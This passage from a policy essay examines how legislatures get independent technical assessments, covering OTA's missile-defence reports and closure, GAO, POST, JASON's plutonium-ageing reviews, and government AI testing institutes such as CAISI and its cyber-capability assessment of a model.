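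On 4 June the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", and SDI's own study team wrote a long critique. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outsiders: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the physics behind the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Under Secretary of Defense. They commended the paper and told Gibbons by telephone not to withdraw it.

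Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. He could also have objected that Carter's acknowledgements thank Kent for his help with the research. Gibbons had picked the reviewers himself, during a dispute about whether his office was fair. They may well have been right about the physics, but a senator who couldn't follow it could not tell whether their verdict was sound or biased in the office's favour.

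The Pentagon's supporters also accused Carter of revealing secrets. He held a high security clearance and had visited the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Before publication, he and his manager at OTA showed a draft to an Army missile defence office, where an official told them it contained sensitive material, but they never obtained formal clearance for it. A Livermore scientist complained that Carter had published ideas not found in the open literature. Carter maintained that the important features of these weapons rested on well-known physics, and that the classified details made no difference at such an early stage. OTA and the Pentagon began drafting a formal procedure for clearing later reports.

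### The later reports and the missing chapters

OTA's board had ordered a full assessment in March 1984. It took a year and a half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*. The advisory panel for OTA's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) included Carter, executives from Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta, and Frederick Seitz, one of three scientists who had written to a senator attacking Carter's paper. Warner saw a list of members while the study was under way and counted about four opponents of SDI for each sympathiser.

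OTA set out to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate over missile defence. It gave no simple verdict on whether missile defence would work, because the answer depended on its purpose.

| Goal of the defence | What OTA concluded |
|---|---|
| Make Soviet planners less sure that an attack on American missile silos would succeed | Fairly well-understood technology might achieve it |
| Stop Soviet missiles from destroying most of the silos | Needs major technological advances |
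| Give cities substantial protection | Needs still more extensive advances |
| Save all or nearly all cities from an unlimited Soviet attack | Does not appear feasible |

Carter had reached much the same view of the last goal, but a legislator who cared mainly about protecting silos would have learned far more from the full report. OTA described five research programmes that Congress could fund, without recommending any of them. They ranged from early deployment of existing technology to slower research that stayed clearly within the treaty limiting missile defences.

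OTA also reported that most analysts expected writing the software to be "a monumental task". Three months later Congress passed a law requiring a further study of feasibility, the system's ability to survive an attack, and the software. The result was OTA's *SDI* (1988).

By then SDI officials were proposing to build the defence in phases. OTA judged that the United States might deploy the first phase between 1995 and 2000 if research and production went extraordinarily fast, and that it might destroy anything from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. It then explained the officials' best reply, that a defence could be useful even if it stopped few warheads. Suppose 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defenders have 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If they fire at random, they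 stop half the warheads but save only about 312 targets, because a target facing three warheads survives only if they stop all three. If they first protect the targets that face a single warhead, they save all 500 of those and another 166 with the remaining interceptors, more than twice as many in total. OTA noted that the defenders would have to tell warheads from decoys to do this, and that nobody had proved the first-phase sensors could.

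OTA's strongest criticism was of the software. The long-distance telephone network had become dependable only through long use and constant modification, but nobody could try out the SDI software in a nuclear war beforehand. OTA therefore saw a "significant probability" that the system would suffer a "catastrophic failure", which it defined as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, in its first real use. SDI officials answered that they could test the software adequately, and that the country had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without complete tests. OTA included their answer in the finding itself. It put no number on the probability, explaining only that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously. That was probably as much as the evidence allowed, though it gave legislators little to weigh against the officials' confidence.

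OTA delivered a classified version to Congress at the end of August 1987. The public version was delayed until May 1988 because the Defense Department had to agree to its contents. OTA complained that the review made little progress until SDI's managers intervened in November 1987 and helped revise the text. The department then agreed to release everything except the last three of the twelve chapters, which dealt with ways an enemy might defeat the system or attack its satellites. OTA published the report with only the tables of contents and main conclusions of those chapters, and protested that the department's position "stifles rational public debate" while keeping nothing from an adversary. Readers had to trust OTA on that last point, much as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic have to trust METR.

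The United States never deployed the system that OTA assessed. This doesn't prove OTA right, because the Cold War ended before the planned deployment dates, removing much of the reason for the programme. Opinions of OTA's work still follow opinions of missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms called the work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988, while Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, said in 2016 that OTA could see the technology would not work as claimed.

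### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in forty years, after promising to shrink Congress's own bureaucracy. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, write that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was looking for an agency to eliminate so that his party would have the moral authority to demand larger cuts from the executive branch. OTA was an easy choice because few people in Congress depended on it.

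Critics of OTA gave cost as one reason to close it, but it took less than one per cent of the legislative branch's budget, so closing it saved little. Even the Heritage Foundation's witness at a hearing in April 1995, who argued for abolishing OTA, said that it did "good work and useful work". Some members tried to move a smaller OTA, with a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million, into the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress. Graves and Schuman say the attempt nearly succeeded, but James Billington, who ran the Library, successfully opposed it.

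Another reason for closing OTA was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the budget bill in the House, said that the research service and the General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, disagreed. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes his figures, which put the share of staff with doctorates at 58 per cent at OTA and 4 per cent at GAO. Later events mostly support Grassley. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had published 16 by April 2020, about as many as OTA used to finish in a year.

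The complaint that OTA was slow had more merit. Graves and Schuman put the average study at 18 months, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that too many reports arrived well after the decision. OTA's defenders replied that it also helped committees through testimony, briefings and short memoranda. That is a reasonable answer for the staff who got the briefings, but it would have done little to help a legislator who needed a finding to cite in a debate.

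OTA was also accused of bias. Marjorie Holt, a Republican, left the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office, while critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House. Grassley, who joined the board in 1987, vouched for the board's oversight of every project. The board's equal split between the parties gave Republicans a real say over formal reports, but not over Carter's paper, which the board never reviewed.

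Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, told Duffany that the Star Wars work helped get the office into trouble. Graves and Schuman agree that Republicans resented the work, but they think the desire for a symbolic cut mattered far more. The timing favours their view, because Congress kept funding OTA for eleven years after Carter's paper, and the office's budget rose in most of those years.

### What Congress has now

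GAO has taken over most of OTA's work. Congress first asked it to try a technology assessment in 2001, and GAO delivered the study, on biometric checks at the border, five months after the June 2002 deadline. It has sped up since it created its current technology team in 2019. In a September 2025 statement that Duffany quotes, GAO said it had published close to 40 assessments since creating the team, or roughly six a year. It also publishes two-page explainers called Spotlights, including one in September 2025 that explains what AI agents are but is not designed to settle whether a particular developer's agent can break into a bank's network.

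GAO has little legal power over private developers. The law entitles it to federal agencies' records, but it can subpoena a company only for records that another law or the company's own agreement already gives it the right to see. If a developer sells to the Pentagon, GAO may be able to examine some records of that contract, but it cannot demand the safety tests of a model that the developer sells to the public. OTA's board had broader subpoena power, and a new board would have it too if Congress appointed one, because Congress never repealed the act that created OTA. No law bars GAO from running its own tests. It has run a laboratory that evaluates the security of computers and networks, so it could probably learn to test AI models if Congress paid for the staff and computing power.

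GAO's funding is uncertain, though. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* was for $933.9 million. For the following year it asked for $860 million and described this as a rise of 5.9 per cent, which means that Congress had given it about $812 million. Even with the increase, it would have a tenth fewer staff than in late 2024. GAO had narrowly avoided a much larger cut. Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026) recalls that in 2025 members of the House tried to cut its funding nearly in half and to stop it from suing, without Congress's approval, for the release of money that the president was withholding. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that such a cut would force him to end all technical assistance to Congress and scale back the science and technology work, although the dispute seems to have had very little to do with technology.

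The Congressional Research Service mostly answers members' questions by summarising other people's research. That helps staff who need a summary of the public evidence on a capability claim, but not those who need evidence that only the developer has. The service never wanted to become OTA, and in 1995 Senate appropriators warned that a merger would substantially harm the service because the two bodies' purposes and methods were so different.

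Supporters of OTA have tried repeatedly to bring it back. They need no new law, only money and a board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. A bill to modernise the office had 51 co-sponsors in the House that year, all but one of them Democrats. Its supporters reintroduced it in the next two Congresses, where it attracted 31 co-sponsors and then 11. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again. Graves and Schuman would prefer two bodies, with GAO's team studying mainly federal programmes and a small new office looking further ahead.

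The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, a draft bill, would build on GAO instead. GAO's technology team currently operates under instructions in budget reports. The draft would establish the team in law, authorise $13.4 million a year until it comes up for renewal after ten years, and promise its staff "complete research independence". GAO could hire AI specialists outside the normal civil service rules. Any member of Congress could ask for help, including an analysis of a technology assessment sent to Congress by the president or a federal agency. For example, if an agency sent Congress an assessment that a model was safe, a sceptical senator could ask GAO to examine the reasoning. However, GAO might not be able to examine the evidence, because the draft adds no power to obtain a private company's records.

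### The British Parliament's smaller office

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has a more modest job than OTA had, but it has lasted longer. It began in 1989, funded by donations, and both Houses of Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Its board includes MPs, peers and outside scientists. Its main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages. A staff adviser, or a doctoral student on a three-month placement, interviews experts, writes the briefing and sends it to outside reviewers. Like OTA, POST avoids making recommendations.

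POST costs little and seldom publishes anything as quotable as Carter's verdict on missile defence, so politicians have less reason to target it for savings or political attack. But its work has less depth than OTA's. In a dispute about what an AI model can do, POST can explain in a few months who disagrees and why. It doesn't test models, and if the developer has kept its results private, most of the experts POST interviews won't have seen them either.

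### Designing an office to last and to answer in time

OTA closed even though its act is still in force, so a law by itself will not keep an office open. OTA needed more people who relied on its work. Only committee chairs, its board and its director could request its main product, and in 1995 the committees were busy defending their own budgets. The Tech FUTURES draft would let every member make requests, which should win GAO's team more supporters but could also bring more requests than it can handle. A legislature could let any member ask for a short answer, but start a long study only when a committee's chair and its senior minority member both sign the request. The second signature would also make it harder to dismiss the result as one party's project.

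Putting the assessors inside a larger agency protects them from a Speaker who wants to abolish a small one, but it exposes them to the larger agency's political opponents. A separate budget line, which the draft requires GAO to propose, would at least make it clear to legislators when they were cutting the assessors' funding.

Fast assessments also carry political risk. Carter's paper was cheap and timely, but it drew far more anger in its first months than a typical OTA report. Even before it came out, Senator Ted Stevens, the board's vice-chairman, had warned that by taking up such partisan subjects Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. Warner wanted the board to approve every publication and the advisory panels to have a veto. Two weeks of board review hardly matters in a year-long study but could make an urgent answer useless, and a veto would let a developer's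 allies on a panel block a finding they disliked. It would be safer for the two parties to agree on a pool of reviewers before any dispute begins. The director could then call on two or three of them at short notice, without having to choose reviewers in the middle of a dispute.

Warner's proposal to print the criticised agency's comments with the report is better, and GAO already did this in his day. For AI, a developer would have a fixed number of days to reply, and the office would publish on time with or without the reply. The review of secret material also needs a deadline. OTA lost nine months and three chapters in 1987 and 1988 because the Defense Department could withhold its agreement for as long as it liked. A legislature could require an agency or developer to identify each passage it wants removed, and explain why, within a few weeks. If the office still disagreed, legislators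 with security clearances could read the passage and decide.

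## A standing panel of outside scientists: JASON and the ageing of nuclear weapons

OTA depended on the Defense Department to clear its secret material, and lost three chapters of a report as a result. JASON, another group of outside advisers, works with secrets routinely. It is a panel of scientists, mostly university professors, who hold top-secret clearances and spend part of each summer answering technical questions for the US government. About twenty physicists started it in January 1960. One of the founders was Charles Townes, whom OTA's director later asked to review Carter's paper on missile defence. (The name is not an acronym. Another founder's wife took it from the Greek myth.)

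### How the panel works

JASON had 30 to 40 members in 2011, according to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, Nature, 2011), and about 70 by 2020, according to *NNSA to Contract for More JASON Work by April* (ExchangeMonitor, 2020). Existing members choose new ones, who can stay as long as they like unless the group's leaders ask them to leave. Gerald Joyce, the biochemist who was about to become its head in 2011, had been a member for 14 years, and half of his colleagues had served longer.

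JASON's members meet in La Jolla, California, for six weeks each summer to work on questions from government agencies. The group takes only specific, answerable questions and tries to answer them by calculating from basic scientific principles. It says it stays out of policy. Members earned $850 a day in 2004, about a tenth of what they could have made as consultants to industry.

An agency's own advisers may be too polite. Finkbeiner imagines a director whose favourite technology does not work. His advisory board recommends further research, but he suspects that they are being kind, so he asks JASON. One sponsor told her that asking JASON was "like throwing raw meat to a lion". She also found a real case, an electric gun that the Army hoped to mount on tanks. JASON calculated that the gun would shoot farther than ordinary artillery, but that nobody could realistically make it small enough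 for a tank, and the Pentagon ended the programme.

JASON has no budget of its own. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government, handles its contracts. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the arrangement used for many years, in which a Pentagon office held a five-year master contract with MITRE and any agency that wanted a study could add an order to it. Congress usually gets JASON's opinion by telling an agency to pay for a study. It has sometimes refused to renew a nuclear weapons programme's funding until JASON had reviewed the programme. In the long dispute over plutonium, the agency whose plans were in question paid for JASON's studies.

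### How long a plutonium core lasts

A pit is the sphere or shell of plutonium at the centre of a nuclear warhead. Conventional explosives squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. In a hydrogen bomb, this first stage, called the primary, sets off a second stage that usually provides most of the energy. If the primary is too weak, the second stage fails completely.

Plutonium is radioactive, so pits slowly damage themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that about one atom in 30,000 decays each year. Each decay disturbs nearby atoms and leaves behind a helium atom. Weapon designers worried that the damage might eventually crack the metal, or that the helium might form bubbles and weaken it.

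The United States made plutonium pits in large numbers at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado until 1989. Since then, Los Alamos National Laboratory has made 31 for one type of warhead, between 2007 and 2011 (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). Congress urgently needs to pay for new factories if the old pits will soon fail, but it has time to decide if they will last a century.

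The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the warheads, told its two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, to estimate the lifetimes of the main types of pit by 30 September 2006. It asked JASON to review their work. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) lists the six questions JASON was asked. Four were about the research programme, such as whether the planned experiments were accurate enough. The fifth was whether the laboratories had produced a "scientifically valid and defensible" lifetime for each weapon, and the last was where they needed to do more work.

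The laboratories had three kinds of evidence:

- Records of old underground nuclear tests, which had used pits of various ages. Some of the important measurements were accurate to between 1 and 3 per cent.
- Experiments on plutonium, including samples mixed with plutonium-238. That form decays much faster, so the samples aged faster than the pits in the stockpile.
- Computer simulations of how a primary would perform as its plutonium aged.

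Their definition of a lifetime was less obvious. The margin, *M*, is how far a weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and *U* is the total uncertainty in the calculation. The laboratories trust a weapon as long as *M* is larger than *U*, and its lifetime ends when the two are equal. In the simplest case, the margin shrinks by a known amount *S* each year and the uncertainty stays the same:

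lifetime = (*M* at the start − *U*) ÷ *S*

To use invented numbers, a weapon with a margin of 10, an uncertainty of 4 and a loss of 0.03 a year would have a lifetime of 200 years. If the uncertainty were 7, the lifetime would be 100 years, even though the metal would be the same. A short lifetime can therefore mean that the plutonium is deteriorating quickly, that the weapon had little margin from the start, or that scientists don't know enough about the weapon. Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with very little margin, the calculated lifetime would depend on how the errors were handled.

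JASON judged the laboratories' method valid and concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", and that there were clear remedies for the others. The underground tests gave no evidence of harmful ageing within a century. Damage to the plutonium alloy partly reversed as displaced atoms settled back into place, and the alloy showed no sign of the swelling that radiation causes in some reactor metals.

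The weakest evidence concerned the metal's strength. Aged plutonium was stronger than new plutonium when experimenters deformed it slowly, but a pit collapses at very high speed, and JASON could not tell whether those measurements mattered. It also said that the laboratories had not yet accounted for some effects that might be larger and might weaken the metal.

The review took more than two years, from the first briefings in July 2004 to the report in November 2006, and an unclassified version followed in January 2007. It did not settle the matter for NNSA. *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA* (Leone, 2019) reports that the agency still put the lifetime of a pit at about 80 years in 2019.

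### The lost contract and the 2019 letter

The Senate's appropriators wanted JASON to study plutonium again in 2019. That spring the Pentagon nearly ended the panel. The Pentagon had been seeking bids for a new master contract since November, but it cancelled the competition on 28 March, three days before the old contract expired, and offered to pay for just one study. Representative Jim Cooper, who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, revealed this at a hearing on 9 April.

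The Pentagon said it wanted to save money and that an open-ended arrangement no longer made sense, according to Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019). The Pentagon said it would still hire JASON for single studies, but critics answered that the panel needed a steady flow of work to survive. NNSA, which had studies under way, stepped in with a $5 million, eight-month contract, reported in ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). It covered three studies, including one on plutonium. Unlike the Pentagon's contract, it did not allow other agencies to add orders.

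Twenty-eight lawmakers from both chambers, most of them Democrats, wrote to the acting defence secretary on 3 May to ask why he had dropped JASON and whether the plutonium study would finish on time. In that year's defence act, Congress then ordered the Pentagon to use the panel "on an ongoing basis". The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020), so the House added $3 million for overheads.

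The plutonium study had shrunk by then. The Senate had asked for an assessment of NNSA's whole effort to understand ageing, which NNSA (2020) told the senators was "too wide in scope" for one summer. NNSA, JASON and the Senate committee's staff had agreed to split the work. JASON would first spend the summer of 2019 on a short letter covering what had changed since 2006. They would then decide whether a full study, lasting several years, was worthwhile.

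JASON finished the letter on 23 November 2019, and NNSA sent it to Congress in April 2020. The unclassified part is less than three pages long. The members reviewed research done since 2006 and heard a brief presentation of the laboratories' plans. The plans "seemed sensible", but JASON said it would need more information to assess them in detail. By then, experiments had found changes in aged plutonium. Assessments showed no "impending issues" for the stockpile, but they relied on computer models that might not be valid for pits that old. JASON also complained that the laboratories had not given the subject enough priority over the previous decade.

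People remember the letter for its last paragraph, in which JASON urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". JASON reasoned that rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long that, even if all went well, some pits in the stockpile would be 80 years old by the time the work was done. But JASON did not say that pits fail at 80, and it had not repeated the 2006 review of each weapon. Liang writes that NNSA's production plans rested partly on this short letter.

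The charge may have helped to produce that paragraph. Its second question was what else the government could do, "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability", to guard against ageing. That wording presupposed manufacturing, and nobody had asked JASON whether to re-establish it, how soon, or on what scale. JASON's answer nevertheless gave it a scientific endorsement. A panel that avoids policy should probably have left the paragraph out or explained how much delay would be dangerous.

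### The study of March 2026

The longer study came after Congress asked again in March 2024, directing NNSA to seek an agreement with JASON to assess the agency's ten-year research plan on plutonium ageing. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *DOE/NNSA budget numbers from FY 2024 Energy and Water Agreement* (2024) reproduces the wording. NNSA had started the plan in 2021, so JASON's main task was to judge whether the research was on course. JASON did the work in 2025.

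JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a two-page summary dated 25 March, lists as its sources information from the laboratories, a military planning document, and reports by NNSA's own advisory committee. The JASON members found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly". Some effects of ageing had appeared since 2010, but none raised doubts about the performance of present weapons.

JASON did not give a new lifetime estimate in years. It expected the laboratories to produce updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon by the 2030 fiscal year if NNSA supported the work properly. An important X-ray machine, meant to photograph plutonium as explosives compress it without setting off a nuclear explosion, was late. JASON wanted experiments with it by 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest. JASON also called some statistical analyses of old data "difficult, and risky", and wanted outside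 reviewers to check them before anyone based an important decision on them.

They then told NNSA to prioritise the X-ray experiments, "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" if ageing caused problems later, but they no longer called for speed.

### Two blank pages

The 2026 summary had the word "Unclassified" in its title, but its distribution notice limited it to NNSA and its contractors. Two groups that oppose the expansion of pit production, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 15 July the Union of Concerned Scientists published the copy it had received. NNSA had removed every word of the findings, citing an exemption that protects agencies' internal deliberations.

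The timing mattered because NNSA was taking public comments on its production plans until 16 July. Lawyers for groups suing over those plans had asked for the study in a letter on 6 July, saying that NNSA had already refused to release it to members of Congress. SRS Watch, a campaign group that follows the planned factory in South Carolina, reproduces the letter in *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) and says that NNSA ignored it.

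In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding asked whether NNSA was suppressing science that ran counter to its programme. He argued that NNSA had every reason to publish the study if it supported the programme. On 7 August, three weeks after the comment period closed, NNSA released all the redacted text except a contact name, but it withheld the full report.

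The two pages contain no weapon designs or performance figures, and nothing else in them looks secret. NNSA had sent the 2019 letter to Congress with a note agreeing with its recommendations. It may have withheld the summary for a routine reason, since agencies often treat advice as part of their private deliberations. But the published letter called for urgent production and the summary did not, so people were bound to suspect that this was why NNSA withheld it.

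### How each side reads the findings

In a draft environmental statement earlier in 2026, NNSA wrote that it needed more pit production both to meet a requirement set by Congress in 2019, for the capacity to make 80 pits a year, and "to mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging". Neither reason depends on any pit failing today. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said more bluntly in 2021 that scientists could prove neither that the pits would fail nor that they would work, and that the best solution was to make new ones "immediately". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) quotes both statements in order to attack them.

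The critics say that ageing is an excuse and that the new pits are for newly designed warheads. They also want NNSA to consider reusing some of the roughly 15,000 pits it has in storage. In *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue that the 2026 study does not support making 80 pits a year, let alone the 205 that NNSA has considered. They suggest that even the urgent tone of 2019 was partly a rebuke to Los Alamos for neglecting both the science and its existing ability to make pits.

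The critics are right that JASON found no present danger and dropped the language of urgency, but some claim more than the study supports. Nuclear Watch New Mexico says the study demonstrates little if any change since 2006, but JASON reported effects that nobody had seen in 2006 and left the laboratories to estimate new lifetimes. SRS Watch says JASON did not make pit production a priority, but JASON's sentence about priorities mentions production as well as the experiments. NNSA can fairly cite it as support for having some capacity to make pits, though not for any particular number or date.

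Both sides also leave out a calculation that a legislator could do on paper. The pits in the stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old, so the youngest date from about 1989. Replacing 4,000 of them at 80 a year would take 50 years. Finishing by 2069, when the youngest turn 80, would have required starting production in 2019. If pits last 100 years, production could start in 2039. If they last 80 years but only 2,000 need replacing, it could start in 2044. JASON's reviews addressed how long pits last, which scientists can study. The urgency depends just as much on how many weapons the country intends to keep, which the president and Congress decide and the reviews did not address.

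### How independent JASON is

JASON lost a major sponsor by insisting on choosing its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told it to add three particular people, and JASON replied that they did not meet its standards. DARPA, which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and handled its contracts with other agencies, ended the relationship. A more senior Pentagon office then took JASON on. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this with the Defense Business Board, another advisory panel, to which the Trump administration had recently appointed political allies.

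JASON is less independent in its funding. NNSA paid for reviews of its own programme, as the Department of Energy did with the polygraph, and JASON has twice lost its main contract. It survived because it had other customers and supporters in Congress. In 2019 NNSA itself rescued JASON, and JASON's letter that year was the most helpful to NNSA of the three. There is no sign that the rescue influenced the letter, which also criticised NNSA's laboratories. Still, a senator could reasonably have wanted someone else to pay for that study.

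JASON's greatest strength is its access. Its members could see classified results from nuclear tests, whereas the National Academies' polygraph committee never saw the classified research on beating the polygraph. However, JASON rarely does experiments, and it learned about plutonium mostly from the laboratories it was judging. If Los Alamos had overlooked a problem with the plutonium, JASON could have noticed a gap in the laboratory's argument but would have been unlikely to discover the problem itself.

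Publication is the weakest point, because JASON's sponsors decide what the public sees. Plutonium is one example. In another, the Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified JASON report on estimating crop production, citing the same protection for internal deliberations. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* mentions an unclassified 2018 report on satellites that the government classified after somebody requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. When Congress orders a study, it could avoid some of this by requiring JASON to send the unclassified summary to the committee and the agency on the same day.

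### Using the model for AI

A legislature could appoint people with security clearances, as JASON does. Some evidence about AI and weapons is secret, including intelligence about who is trying to build such weapons. A standing panel whose members already had clearances could start work without waiting months for background checks. But clearances would only give the panel access to government information. NNSA could show JASON the plutonium data because the government owns the weapons laboratories. The government does not own Anthropic or Google, so an AI panel would also need the developers' agreement or a law requiring them to cooperate.

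It would also be useful for a panel to return to the same question. In 2006 JASON listed experiments that the laboratories still needed to do. In 2019 it found that they had made progress on some of the recommendations but had neglected the subject as a whole. Two years later NNSA had a ten-year plan, which JASON also reviewed. An agency finds it harder to ignore advice when the same group will return to check on it. For AI, a panel could give each new model the same set of laboratory-planning tasks and compare its results with those of the first model, so that it would notice small gains adding up.

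Recruiting the panel would be harder, because experts on frontier models often work for developers, whereas JASON's academics do not depend on the weapons laboratories for their income. JASON learned a new field in the 1990s, when it took on biological weapons and recruited biologists, who taught some of the physicists to sequence DNA. It also wrote about AI in 2017, in a January report for the Pentagon and a December report on health care, long before today's models existed.

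The plutonium reviews drew on decades of measurements, a very precisely known radioactive decay rate, and records of real nuclear explosions, an advantage no AI panel will have. Physicists can also use theory to rule out some threats. In 2008 intelligence officials asked JASON whether high-frequency gravitational waves could threaten national security, and it answered that the proposed uses were "fundamentally wrong" and there could be no threat. No existing theory of AI models would let a panel declare a dangerous capability impossible without testing for it.

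Plutonium also changes slowly. More than six years passed between the 2019 letter and the 2026 summary, and JASON was still judging the same pits, which were only slightly older. AI models change much faster. If a panel met only in the summer, a question that came up in September would wait until the following year. An AI panel would need members who could meet at short notice and technical staff who could run tests between meetings.

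## Government AI testing institutes

Some governments already employ technical staff who test frontier models year-round. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Both belong to the executive branch, so a legislature sees their results only if the executive publishes or shares them. In June 2026, American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

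### How an institute tests a model

An institute can test a model before release only if the developer provides it, and neither the American nor the British institute can force a developer to do so. They sign voluntary agreements instead. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes three that the American institute, CAISI, signed in May 2026. They allow tests before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers need those versions because the released model may refuse a dangerous task that it is able to do.

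A government institute can also hire people with security clearances, who can compare a model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. According to its NIST web page, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, but it also works with defence and intelligence bodies.

One of its reports shows what a legislature can get from a government testing institute. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, which it planned to make available for anyone to download by the end of the month. A week later CAISI (2026) and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of how well Kimi could carry out cyberattacks.

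The first test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome, and measured how far Kimi got toward a working attack on each. Kimi scored 32 per cent, and the best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, scored 24 per cent. Kimi never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run code of their choice. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

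The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi got to step 17 and the leading American models got to step 28.5, but Kimi finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers said a real network might be harder to attack because theirs had no defenders, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. They also warned that they had run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

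A committee could use this assessment because CAISI named the model, the tasks and the comparison, and delivered it in a week. CAISI didn't measure uplift, or how much the model would help a criminal, so the assessment shows only what the model can do alone.

### Three names and no statute

The Biden administration founded the American body in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024.

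The institute looked vulnerable after President Trump took office. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that some Republican senators, including Todd Young and Mike Rounds, were resisting moves to gut it, but that nobody had yet introduced a bill in that Congress to authorise it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute and renamed it CAISI. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, who saw the decision as a sign of bipartisan support. CAISI then renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. The institute got its third name in 2026, when Trump began to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

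No statute sets out CAISI's duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to it. Its staff are highly regarded and include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, but it has little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that, with more than three times the staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts the British budget at about eight times as much. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

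### From new agreements to a halt in publication

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

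On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the order with comments from researchers at that think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Officials had 60 days to do two things:

- Set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models qualify.
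- Design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

The 30 days is a maximum, down from 90 in an earlier draft, so a developer who offered the government a week would still comply with the arrangement. The order rules out any compulsory licence. James Sanders of CNAS notes that it covers only cyber risks, not biological ones, and only models that a developer intends to release. A company could use a more powerful model internally without offering it for review.

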